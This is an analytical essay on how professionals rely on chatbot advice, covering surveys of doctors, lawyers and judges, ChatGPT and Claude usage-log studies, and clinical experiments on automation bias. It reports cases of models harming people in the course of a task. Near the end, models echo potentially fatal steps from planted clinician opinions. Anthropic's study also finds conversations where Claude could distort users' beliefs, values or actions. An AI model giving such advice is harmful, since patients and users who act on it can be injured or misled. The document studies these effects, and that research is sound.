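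The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) is more useful because it counts lawyers and comes from an organisation with no AI product to sell. AI use rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. ChatGPT was the most common tool, used by 63% of AI users, or about 39% of all respondents. The most common task was legal research, at 53%, which is probably also a share of AI users and so about a third of all respondents. The announcement does not give the number of respondents or the bar's method of choosing them.

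"Legal research" can mean finding a statute's text or asking whether a client should sue, and only the second involves advice on a decision. In an earlier survey, Law360's *AI Survey*, 55% of respondents had no intention of using generative AI to review and analyse contracts, which suggests that many lawyers were wary of handing over analysis.

### Federal judges

The best sample in this field is of judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in December 2025, and 112 replied.

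The questionnaire listed 12 AI tools and asked how often the judges used each in their work. About 62% had used at least one. While 29% had used ChatGPT, only 4.5% used it every week and nobody used it daily. Judges preferred tools built into legal databases, such as Westlaw's AI research feature, which 38% had used.

A second question covered what the judges used AI for. Legal research was the most common answer, at 30%. Of the 110 judges who answered, five (4.5%) ticked "Inform decisions" and two (1.8%) ticked "Make decisions". If the sample is representative, 1.8% would be about 30 federal judges, but the true number could easily be close to zero or several times higher. The questionnaire did not define "make decisions", so the two judges may have meant anything from a ruling to the order of a day's hearings.

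The gap between 30% and 4.5% is odd, because a judge who uses AI to find precedents and then relies on them in a ruling has used it to inform a decision. Most of the judges who used AI for research evidently did not see it that way, so the 4.5% depends partly on how judges classify their work.

A random sample does not help much if the people who reply are unusual. Of the 502 judges sampled, 69 reported using a listed tool, 43 reported using none, and 390 did not answer. The share of the sample that had used AI could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 had, to 91%, if all of them had. The true figure is almost certainly well inside those limits, but Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that an interest in AI could have made judges more or less likely to reply.

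### Civil servants

Blease and colleagues' 2025 paper cites a November 2023 survey of 938 UK public-sector professionals in health, the emergency services, education and social work. Of these, 22% used generative AI and 45% knew of colleagues who did. The respondents poorly represent the officials who advise ministers, and the survey is old for such a fast-changing subject. The chat logs from Everett and Bellingham are better evidence of what officials ask, but they don't show how many officials use chatbots this way.

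One user can have many colleagues, so a gap like the one between 45% and 22% would appear even if every answer were honest. In an office of ten where two people openly use ChatGPT, 20% are users and everyone knows a colleague who is. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that people hide their own use.

### How far the figures fall

The table gives each result as a percentage of everyone who answered the question. The Texas figures for ChatGPT and legal research, and all but the first figure for British GPs, were originally percentages of users and have been recalculated to match.

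| Group, 2026 publication | Headline | Narrower measure of use | Most common task | Closest to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors (AMA) | 81%, use or "awareness" | 72%, at least one named use | 39%, research summaries | 17%, assistive diagnosis |
| British GPs (Blease and colleagues) | 52%, generative AI | 35%, ChatGPT | 27%, letters | 14%, differential diagnosis |
| Texas lawyers (State Bar of Texas) | 62%, any AI | 39%, ChatGPT | about 33%, legal research | none reported |
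| US federal judges (Jaitley and colleagues) | 62%, any listed AI tool | 29%, ChatGPT | 30%, legal research | 4.5%, "inform decisions" |

For the three groups with a figure in the last column, the headline figure is about 4 to 14 times as high. The last column measures consultation rather than reliance, since a GP who dismisses every diagnosis the chatbot lists is still counted in the 14%. Some of the use counted in the earlier columns also influences decisions, because a summary can affect what its reader decides.

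### SAP's poll of executives

Polling of executives comes largely from companies that sell AI. In March 2025 the German software company SAP, which sells AI to businesses, announced that 44% of senior executives would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned to make. According to SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), another 38% would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. Fortune (2025) and several other outlets repeated the results.

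SAP paid for the poll, which the market research firm Wakefield Research conducted online among 300 top executives of US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Wakefield invited them by email. Outsource Accelerator's *American CEOs trust AI over peers for business insight* dates the fieldwork to 9–20 December 2024. Executives who made time for a survey about AI shortly before Christmas may have liked the subject more than most executives do.

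SAP describes the 44% result in two ways. In the press release, the executives override their own decision after seeing AI insights. In the infographic *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), they would "trust generative AI to override" it. The first wording describes reliance on advice and the second is closer to delegation, so the result cannot be interpreted without knowing which the respondents had in mind.

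The two documents also differ on another result. The release states that 74% of executives have more confidence in AI for advice than in family and friends, whereas the infographic has "colleagues and friends" and specifies business advice. An executive could reasonably trust AI more than a relative or friend on a business question, but trusting it more than a colleague with relevant expertise would be much more surprising. The infographic's wording does not separate these cases.

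Above all, the question was about what executives would do rather than their past decisions. Most sensible people would say that they might change a plan if good new analysis contradicted it, whether it came from a consultant, a spreadsheet or a chatbot. Krafton's chief executive might well have said so too, but he went ahead with his plan to cancel the earnout despite a ChatGPT answer that this would be difficult. It would have been more informative to ask executives how many planned decisions they had reversed in the past year, and how many of those reversals began with an AI system's answer.

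Shein (2025), in *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice*, adds that 85% of the board members in the poll preferred AI's advice, compared with 58% of the other executives. Directors may be more deferential to AI, or they may have more reason to sound enthusiastic, since shareholders expect boards to have an AI strategy.

SAP sponsored the poll, so it had an interest in questions that would produce striking answers, though this does not make the numbers false. Coyle, the chief AI officer of SAP Americas, later cited the poll in *AI's rise to the C-suite* as evidence of a "profound shift" in how leaders make decisions.

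### Hiding use and exaggerating it

People who fear criticism for using a chatbot have a reason to deny it, even in an anonymous survey. If the fear fades, reported use can rise much faster than actual use. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes AI in British medicine as moving from "taboo to tool". For example, if 40% of GPs used generative AI in the first year and 60% of those users admitted it, a survey would show 24%. If 55% used it a year later and 95% of them admitted it, the survey would show 52%. Reported use would have more than doubled, roughly as it did between 2025 and 2026, but actual use would have grown by less than half.

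In the 2025 survey, the few GPs whose employers had prohibited generative AI were more likely than others to report using it. Perhaps some employers banned it because their staff were already using it. A ban did not stop everyone from admitting use, but nobody knows how many GPs hid it.

Concealment is probably a bigger problem when people report on others' AI use than when they report on their own. Jaitley and colleagues also asked judges about their staff, and 40% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. But 20% of judges formally prohibit AI in chambers, and one wrote that anyone caught using it would probably lose their job. A clerk in those chambers who uses ChatGPT is unlikely to mention it. A staff member had used the AI tool for each of the two US orders that judges withdrew in 2025.

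Survey researchers can use a list experiment to partly overcome respondents' reluctance to admit that they consult chatbots. They give half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I work from home on Fridays", and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same four plus "I have asked a chatbot how to decide a case". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, about 20% have asked a chatbot how to decide a case, though no individual has had to say so directly. The method needs a large sample, so it would work better for GPs or lawyers than for federal judges.

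Where AI is fashionable, people over-report their use of it instead. A law firm that wants to look modern has reason to report every tool it has bought, and an executive whose company has spent millions on AI may not want to say that she ignores it. A single profession can face both pressures. Jaitley and colleagues point out that a judge might under-report AI use to protect the traditions of the judiciary, or over-report it to seem up to date.

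Fifteen judges reported using at least one AI tool in their work, three of them every week, but later in the survey ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Some may have thought that only work on cases counted. One judge had used ChatGPT to outline a legal education course but never for a case, and could honestly have answered either way.

### What respondents cannot know

Even an honest respondent may not know how much a chatbot's answer influenced her. Suppose a GP sees a 70-year-old with a new headache and suspects a tension headache. She asks ChatGPT what else it could be, and the list includes giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. She orders a blood test. Six months later she may remember thinking of the condition herself, since she learned about it in medical school and it seems obvious once mentioned. Another GP may credit the chatbot with a test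 he would have ordered anyway.

Neither GP recorded a first judgment, so both would have to guess the answer to the counterfactual test. The influence would be even harder to notice if the chatbot had only confirmed what they already thought.

The surveys of doctors and judges avoid this problem by asking about tasks, which people can report more accurately than influence, but the results cannot show reliance. Usage logs have the same limitation, although they at least record what people typed. A better survey would ask GPs to write down a diagnosis before opening the chatbot and another afterwards, for their next ten patients. That would provide the initial diagnosis that the existing surveys lack, but it would probably also make the GPs think harder than usual before asking.

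## What usage logs show about requests for advice

Survey respondents have to remember what they asked a chatbot, but the company that runs it may still have their exact words in its usage logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have used logs from ChatGPT and Claude to study what people ask. Work-related questions make up about a tenth of the messages people send to ChatGPT from personal accounts, and requests for advice on a decision at work probably make up much less.

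### How a log study works

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message at random from each. To protect users' privacy, software removed names and other identifying details, and no researcher read any of the messages. A language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted each message into categories using written definitions. Its input included up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" means nothing on its own.

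This made it hard to check the model's work directly, so the researchers tested it on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Three people labelled 149 messages, and the researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the main classification, kappa was 0.74 between the model and the majority label, and averaged 0.60 between pairs of people. The model therefore seems to label messages about as well as a person does, but people often disagree about which label is right. According to Anthropic, WildChat contains more casual and creative use than ordinary Claude traffic, so it may be a poor test of how well the model labels questions from work.

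The sample covers adults with personal accounts (Free, Plus and Pro). It leaves out deleted conversations, users who were not logged in, and those who had opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages. Krafton's chief executive deleted his chat about the earnout, and the mayor of Bellingham was not logged in, so a study with these rules would have missed conversations like theirs. The sample probably also misses many lawyers, who have more reason than most people to opt out.

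### Asking, Doing and Expressing

Chatterji and colleagues divide messages by what the user wants from ChatGPT.

| Category | What the user wants | All messages | Work messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Information or advice, to be better informed or decide better | 49% | 35% |
| Doing | A finished task or product, such as an email or computer code | 40% | 56% |
| Expressing | Neither, for example when sharing a feeling | 11% | 9% |

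People at work mostly ask ChatGPT to produce something, usually text. Requests to write or edit text make up nearly 35% of work messages, about the same share as all work questions combined.

In June 2025 about 27% of messages concerned work. If 35% of those were Asking, work-related Asking made up about 9.5% of all messages (0.27 × 0.35). But the 35% is an average over a different period, that of the whole sample, in which about a third of messages concerned work. Using a third instead of 27% gives about 12%, so "a tenth" is a fair summary. At the volume of June 2025, that was about 250 million messages a day.

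### Why a tenth is the wrong figure for advice

Asking includes a lot of plain fact-finding, and one example in its definition is "What was the inflation rate last year?" All seven prompts that the British government released from Peter Kyle's account would probably count as Asking, although he sought advice on what to do only in his questions about podcasts.

A second classification in the same study covers decisions more directly. Chatterji and colleagues matched messages to a standard list of work activities supported by the US Department of Labor, much as Tomlinson and colleagues had done for Microsoft in *Working with AI* (2025). "Making decisions and solving problems" accounted for 10.6% of work messages, or about 3% of all messages. This category also includes problems that don't involve a choice, and the labels are unreliable. When two people sorted 100 messages into these activities,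 their agreement was low (kappa = 0.36).

In the paper's data, about 50% of work messages fall under two broad functions. One is handling information, and the other, which accounts for 23% of work messages, is making decisions, giving advice, solving problems and thinking creatively. The paper states the total as about 58%, but that figure includes 7.7% for working with computers, which belongs to neither function.

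The estimate of a tenth could also be too low, because a request to draft a recommendation counts as Doing. If a civil servant types "Write a memo on whether to build the bypass", ChatGPT has to choose a side or at least decide which arguments to include, so the memo contains advice that nobody explicitly requested. The strategy that ChatGPT wrote for Krafton and the tender requirement it worded in Bellingham would probably count as Doing too. If one in ten of the Doing messages at work leaves a judgment to ChatGPT, advice would account for about another 1.5% of all messages. The classifier also labelled messages as Doing somewhat more often than people did.

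A few percent of all messages therefore seems a reasonable guess for advice on decisions at work. The true share could easily be 1% or 10%, depending mostly on how much of a drafted memo counts as advice.

### Managers, doctors and lawyers

The researchers combined the messages of about 40,000 users with publicly available information about their jobs. Among people in computer-related occupations, 47% of work messages were Asking, compared with 32% among people in non-professional jobs such as clerical and service work. Adjusting for age, education and other differences narrows the gap somewhat but does not eliminate it.

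Making decisions and solving problems was the most common work activity in managers' work messages and the second most common among health professionals, after documenting and recording information. Writing accounted for 52% of the work messages of people in management and business. The two classifications overlap, so a manager's request for a memo on whether to close an office would count as both writing and making a decision.

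For legal occupations, the study ranks only one activity, documenting information, because its privacy rule excludes any result based on fewer than 100 users. It also has no separate category for politicians or civil servants. It is therefore most informative about large occupational groups and provides very little information about the officials whose chatbot use has attracted the most attention.

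### Whether the share has moved since 2025

Asking rose from about 46% of all messages in July 2024 to 51.6% in late June 2025. Over roughly the same year, the share of messages about work fell from 47% to 27% because personal use grew faster. If 35% of work messages were Asking throughout, work-related Asking fell from about 16% of all messages to under 10%, even though the number of such messages per day more than tripled, from about 75 million to 250 million.

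OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, published in August 2026, reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing (having it carry out tasks) at work as outside it. The ratio was already about two in June 2025, so the newer result gives little reason to think that people at work have moved either towards advice or away from it. In June 2025, 27% of messages concerned work and about 56% of those were Doing, which comes to 15% of all messages. Doing made up 34.6% of all messages, which leaves 19.5% that were Doing outside work. Since 73% of messages were outside work, about 27% of those were Doing, roughly half the rate at work.

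Business accounts could show a different trend. OpenAI now publishes the three categories as a continuing series, but it leaves out enterprise accounts and its coding product, Codex. It acknowledges that the data probably under-represent business use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) has the same gap. A minister's adviser who uses her department's licence, or an executive with a company account, is missing from all these figures. Such people may ask for more advice than other users, since they can often upload confidential papers they would not put into a personal account. Or they may use chatbots mostly to tidy up documents.

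### Guidance on health, money and law

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures a much narrower category than Asking. It counts only conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives, for example with a question beginning "Should I…?", and excludes requests for objective information. Roughly 6% of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, met this definition. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the qualifying conversations, careers for 26% and personal finance for 11%.

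The 6% cannot be compared directly with ChatGPT's 49%, because the users differ and one study counts conversations while the other counts messages. Still, a gap this large suggests that most of what counts as Asking is not a request to be told what to do. The 6% also leaves out most of the advice that matters to employers and governments. It includes a manager asking whether to leave her job, but probably not one asking whether to dismiss an employee.

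*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study to which Stanford University researchers contributed, covers about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. It rated 56% of the conversations that could be assessed as consequential or higher, with "consequential" meaning that the work affects other people or is hard to undo. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that 12% were high-stakes, rising to nearly a quarter for legal and financial guidance. This goes against earlier research suggesting that people keep important tasks away from AI.

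The Stanford researchers also found that people led the work in 72% of conversations. According to Captain Compliance, people used about 13% of high-stakes output directly and more often adapted it or read it to understand the issue. But a person who leads a conversation can still rely heavily on the answers, as Changhan Kim did at Krafton.

The 13% is also less certain than it looks because the classifier's only input is the chat. If a lawyer copies a clause into a contract, the log doesn't show whether she then changed it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that when a researcher's question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will give one even if the conversation offers little evidence.

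### Conversations in which users hand over judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the log study that comes closest to measuring deference. It covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and looks for three ways a conversation could leave a person less able to run their own life. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In *reality distortion*, Claude convinces the person that the forest is only scrubland. In *value judgment distortion*, Claude leads them to put economic needs above the environment, even though this goes against their own values. In *action distortion*, the person asks Claude to write their public comment and submits one that misstates their position.

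Logs rarely contain a person's real values, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential for these distortions. "Mild" action distortion means seeking input on minor decisions but keeping control. "Moderate" means repeatedly asking "what should I do" about significant decisions, and "severe" means handing over many decisions in different areas of life. Anthropic published these approximate rates.

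| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A chart in Anthropic's summary shows moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5.6% on health, 3% on law and government, and 1.2% on business and finance. (The paper gives slightly lower figures for the first two, about 8% and 5%.) People seem to hand over judgment more readily about their private lives than about business.

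The business figure may be low partly because the definitions concern personal values. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference, which they regard as often harmless. An official who accepts Claude's traffic forecast without checking it has deferred to Claude, but she is not disempowered under this framework if the forecast is accurate and the decision fits her values.

The validation also used a loose measure of agreement. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, including "none", so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

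Signs that a distortion had actually happened were much rarer. Signs of action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, typically when a user regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. This could mean people are handing over more judgment, or that different people are submitting ratings.

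### Whether ChatGPT improves decisions

Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT creates economic value by supporting decisions, especially in jobs that depend on knowledge. They point out that educated professionals ask more questions at work, and that users seem more satisfied with responses to Asking messages than to Doing messages.

The evidence on user satisfaction is weak. The researchers had a model estimate satisfaction from the user's next message, and its estimates agreed only slightly with human labels (kappa = 0.14), though it rated messages that followed a thumbs-up good far more often than bad. Satisfied users may also have received bad advice. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their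 own values or judgment, which suggests that some people like advice until they see its consequences.

Usage logs seldom record what the user decided, let alone how well the decision turned out or whether the user would have made the same one without the chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges in its study of personal guidance that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

Privacy protection makes this harder to fix. Reporters could match some of the Washington State chats to later documents because they knew which city the chats came from. Researchers who study usage logs deliberately remove such details. This is a good reason to trust them with sensitive conversations, but it means that the claim about decision support, though plausible, remains untested.

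### The companies that hold the logs

Six of the seven people who wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* list OpenAI as an affiliation, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT to businesses. The same data would support describing the product as "decision support" or as a tool for "looking things up and rewriting emails", but the first description is more attractive. The numbers seem less open to commercial bias, because the researchers published most of their prompts and anyone can use their percentages to reach a less flattering estimate. Anthropic has also published evidence that Claude sometimes encourages harmful dependence, which a company concerned only with sales would probably have withheld.

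The Stanford study came from an Anthropic pilot for outside researchers. The researchers chose their own questions and were free to publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic selected the groups, paid for the analysis and reviewed the results before releasing them. It withheld one set of results from a team at Oxford because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading categories. That may well have been the right decision, but the team could not read the conversations to check. The chats from Everett and Bellingham are a much smaller sample, but reporters who had no stake in ChatGPT could read them in full.

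## Experiments in which doctors receive chatbot advice

Experiments can show what doctors would have decided without a chatbot and whether those decisions were right, which usage logs cannot. Researchers give doctors cases that experts have already judged and control what advice the doctors see. Since 2024, these experiments have mostly found that chatbots raise doctors' average scores. They have also found that doctors reject a lot of good advice and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones.

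### Two trials with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

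The doctors hardly benefited from having access to a strong chatbot. One proposed explanation is that they did not know how to prompt it, which is plausible because about a third had never used generative AI before. They may also have read good answers and rejected them. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A second trial by the same group, published in 2025, tested decisions about patients' care. The doctors with a chatbot did better on several tasks but spent more time on each case, according to *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a statement from one of the hospitals involved. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from thinking for longer. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

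### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to make GPT-4 a better partner for doctors by instructing it to analyse a case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy US doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025. In one group, GPT-4 gave its opinion before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted the case and the answer into the chatbot and could then revise the answer.

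| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then GPT-4 | 82% |
| GPT-4 first, then doctor | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for GPT-4 alone. That appears to be the median, which was 89.5%, so it should not be set against the doctors' averages.)

The doctors who answered first and then consulted GPT-4 scored 75% before seeing its advice and 82% afterward. Some of that rise could come from having a second look. The ten-point advantage of the group that saw GPT-4's opinion first is better evidence, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups of doctors.

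It is less clear whether it matters if doctors consult GPT-4 before or after giving their own answer. The three-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who consulted GPT-4 first scored 8.9 points higher. Among doctors who answered first, scores on these items rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12.

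Neither group of doctors did better than GPT-4 alone. The gap was not statistically significant, but the comparison used only 30 of GPT-4's answers, too few to establish that the doctors matched it.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, and attributed the better result to their instructions. They may be right, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But only 8% of their doctors were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience could explain some of the improvement.

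### 736 answers before and after advice

Chanda and colleagues recorded when doctors changed their minds and whether they were right to. The 46 participants came from 21 countries, all worked in dermatology, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. A doctor first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook before its language model answers. The doctor judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original answer.

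| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse.

No control group reconsidered its answers without advice, so the doctors might have corrected themselves anyway. The detailed counts suggest that this happened very little. Doctors were wrong at first in 215 cases. They corrected 110 of the 171 where CORA was right and none of the 44 where CORA was also wrong. If rereading the question had helped much, doctors should have corrected a few of those 44, although CORA's wrong answers may have steered some of them away from the correct answer.

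Doctors who were initially wrong adopted CORA's correct advice in 110 cases, or 64.3% of the time, a measure called relative AI reliance. In 48 other cases, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%.

The doctors lost 61 right answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice. In the other six harmful changes, they abandoned a right answer even though CORA agreed with it. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time. If every question counts equally, they lost more by relying on CORA too little than through the "false reliance" in the paper's title. A hospital might still worry more about the 17, since a patient whose doctor drops a right diagnosis on bad advice is worse off because of the software.

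### What a supporting citation does

Both rates looked very different when the doctor judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted the advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

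The doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported an incorrect one, even though citations are meant to help doctors catch mistakes. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and that doctors did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

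However, the doctors rated the cited passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer; the researchers did not assign citation support at random. Suppose a doctor hesitates between eczema and psoriasis, chooses eczema, and is immediately convinced when CORA answers psoriasis. She will probably read the cited passage generously and mark it as supportive, although she changed her mind before reading it. The table would look the same whether the citations persuaded doctors or doctors who were already persuaded rated them more favorably, and probably both happened.

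The 92% and 34.8% rates of resistance to wrong advice describe different cases, so the gap doesn't establish that citations weakened the doctors' judgment, although the abstract's wording (resistance "fell") suggests it. Some questions may have had wrong answers that were easier to believe and easier to find a passage for. The 34.8% estimate is also imprecise because the supported group had only 23 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

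The doctors had good reason to pay attention to citations. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought a citation supported CORA's answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But their 92% resistance also led them to miss some right answers. In the 75 disagreements without a supportive citation where either the doctor or CORA was right, CORA was right in 50. The doctors ended with 40 right answers in these cases, and would have had 50 if they had always switched to CORA's answer.

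A better experiment would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only share its topic, or no passages at all. Chanda and colleagues propose something similar. They also cite a study in which citations increased people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers chose the citations at random. This suggests that a citation can have an effect regardless of its content, but the participants were not experts, and trust is not the same as reliance.

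### Errors planted on purpose

CORA made too few mistakes for a precise measure of doctors' resistance to wrong advice. Researchers can solve this by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who received erroneous recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the chatbot. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, random assignment to the two groups, and graders who did not know which group a doctor was in.

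According to Chanda and colleagues' summary of the trial, flawed suggestions reduced doctors' accuracy despite their training in AI. Because the trial randomly assigned which doctors saw the errors, it is stronger evidence of cause than Chanda and colleagues' own citation result. It also suggests that a course on AI is not enough to protect doctors, although the trial could not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

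Older experiments with other kinds of AI give an idea of how large the effect can be. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

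Explanations may not help doctors much when the advice is biased. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

These experiments measure how doctors respond to an error, but they are weak evidence of how much harm errors do overall. An adviser that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40 is much less accurate than a good modern chatbot is on most written cases, and a doctor who used such an adviser for a month might learn to distrust it.

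### Good advice that doctors leave out

Doctors can also see good advice and not use it, as many did in a trial reported in *First, do NOHARM*, by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues. The researchers adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. In April 2026, 101 generalist doctors each wrote treatment plans for six of the cases, using ordinary references for two, GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two.

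Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, and software compared each plan with their ratings. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the plan's actions that are appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan that contains no errors but covers only half of what the patient needs has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. The researchers also gave more weight to more serious errors.

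The doctors' plans scored higher when they could use GPT-5.4 or any tools they chose than when they had only ordinary references. The difference was larger between doctors who used AI and those who did not, but this could partly reflect which doctors chose to use it or which cases they found difficult. Even with help, doctors scored below the leading models working alone.

A possible explanation, based on the chat records, is that doctors who used the assistant sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and GPT-5.4's responses in those chats. The doctors must therefore have contributed something the model missed, whereas in the previous trials, doctors using a model never clearly outperformed the model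 alone.

Some of the omissions may not be real failures. The scoring software often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor who always tells patients to come back if they feel worse may not bother to write it down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, although they had told the doctors to be comprehensive.

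Leaving things out can still be dangerous. When the researchers tested the AI systems alone, following their recommendations could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doctors who check a chatbot's answer for mistakes will naturally look at what it recommends, and could easily overlook a test it never mentioned. (Doing nothing at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.)

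A larger study in China found a similar gap between the model and the doctors it was helping. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 doctors. The plans scored 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 when doctors could search a medical knowledge base, and 66.3 when they used an AI system built on the same knowledge base. More than half of the improvement therefore came with search access alone. The AI system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the doctors using it. The score measures how many of an expert panel's requirements a plan mentions, which may favour software that lists everything. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a medical technology company.

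### How a doctor's opinion pulls the model's answer

A second opinion is valuable because the person giving it might notice something the first doctor missed. Both doctors and language models are less likely to notice it if they have already been told the first doctor's diagnosis.

In a sample of 58 cases from their trial, Everett and colleagues found that the doctor's opinion sometimes influenced GPT-4, even though the model was instructed to disregard it. When GPT-4 went first, its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases, compared with 48% when the doctor went first and pasted in an answer.

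Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a doctor's opinion affects a model's answers, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first diagnosed a case alone, then received the same case with a doctor's opinion attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. The researchers wrote the opinions for the experiment. Some contained the right diagnosis, and others left it out and suggested tests or treatments that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

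Every model did better when given a good opinion from a doctor. The right diagnosis appeared in the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of this gain came from copying, since the doctor's list already contained the diagnosis. A misleading opinion lowered the figure by 5.4 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o's figure fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

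Expert raters judged that some of the steps in the misleading opinions could have led to a patient's death. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps at least once, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting.

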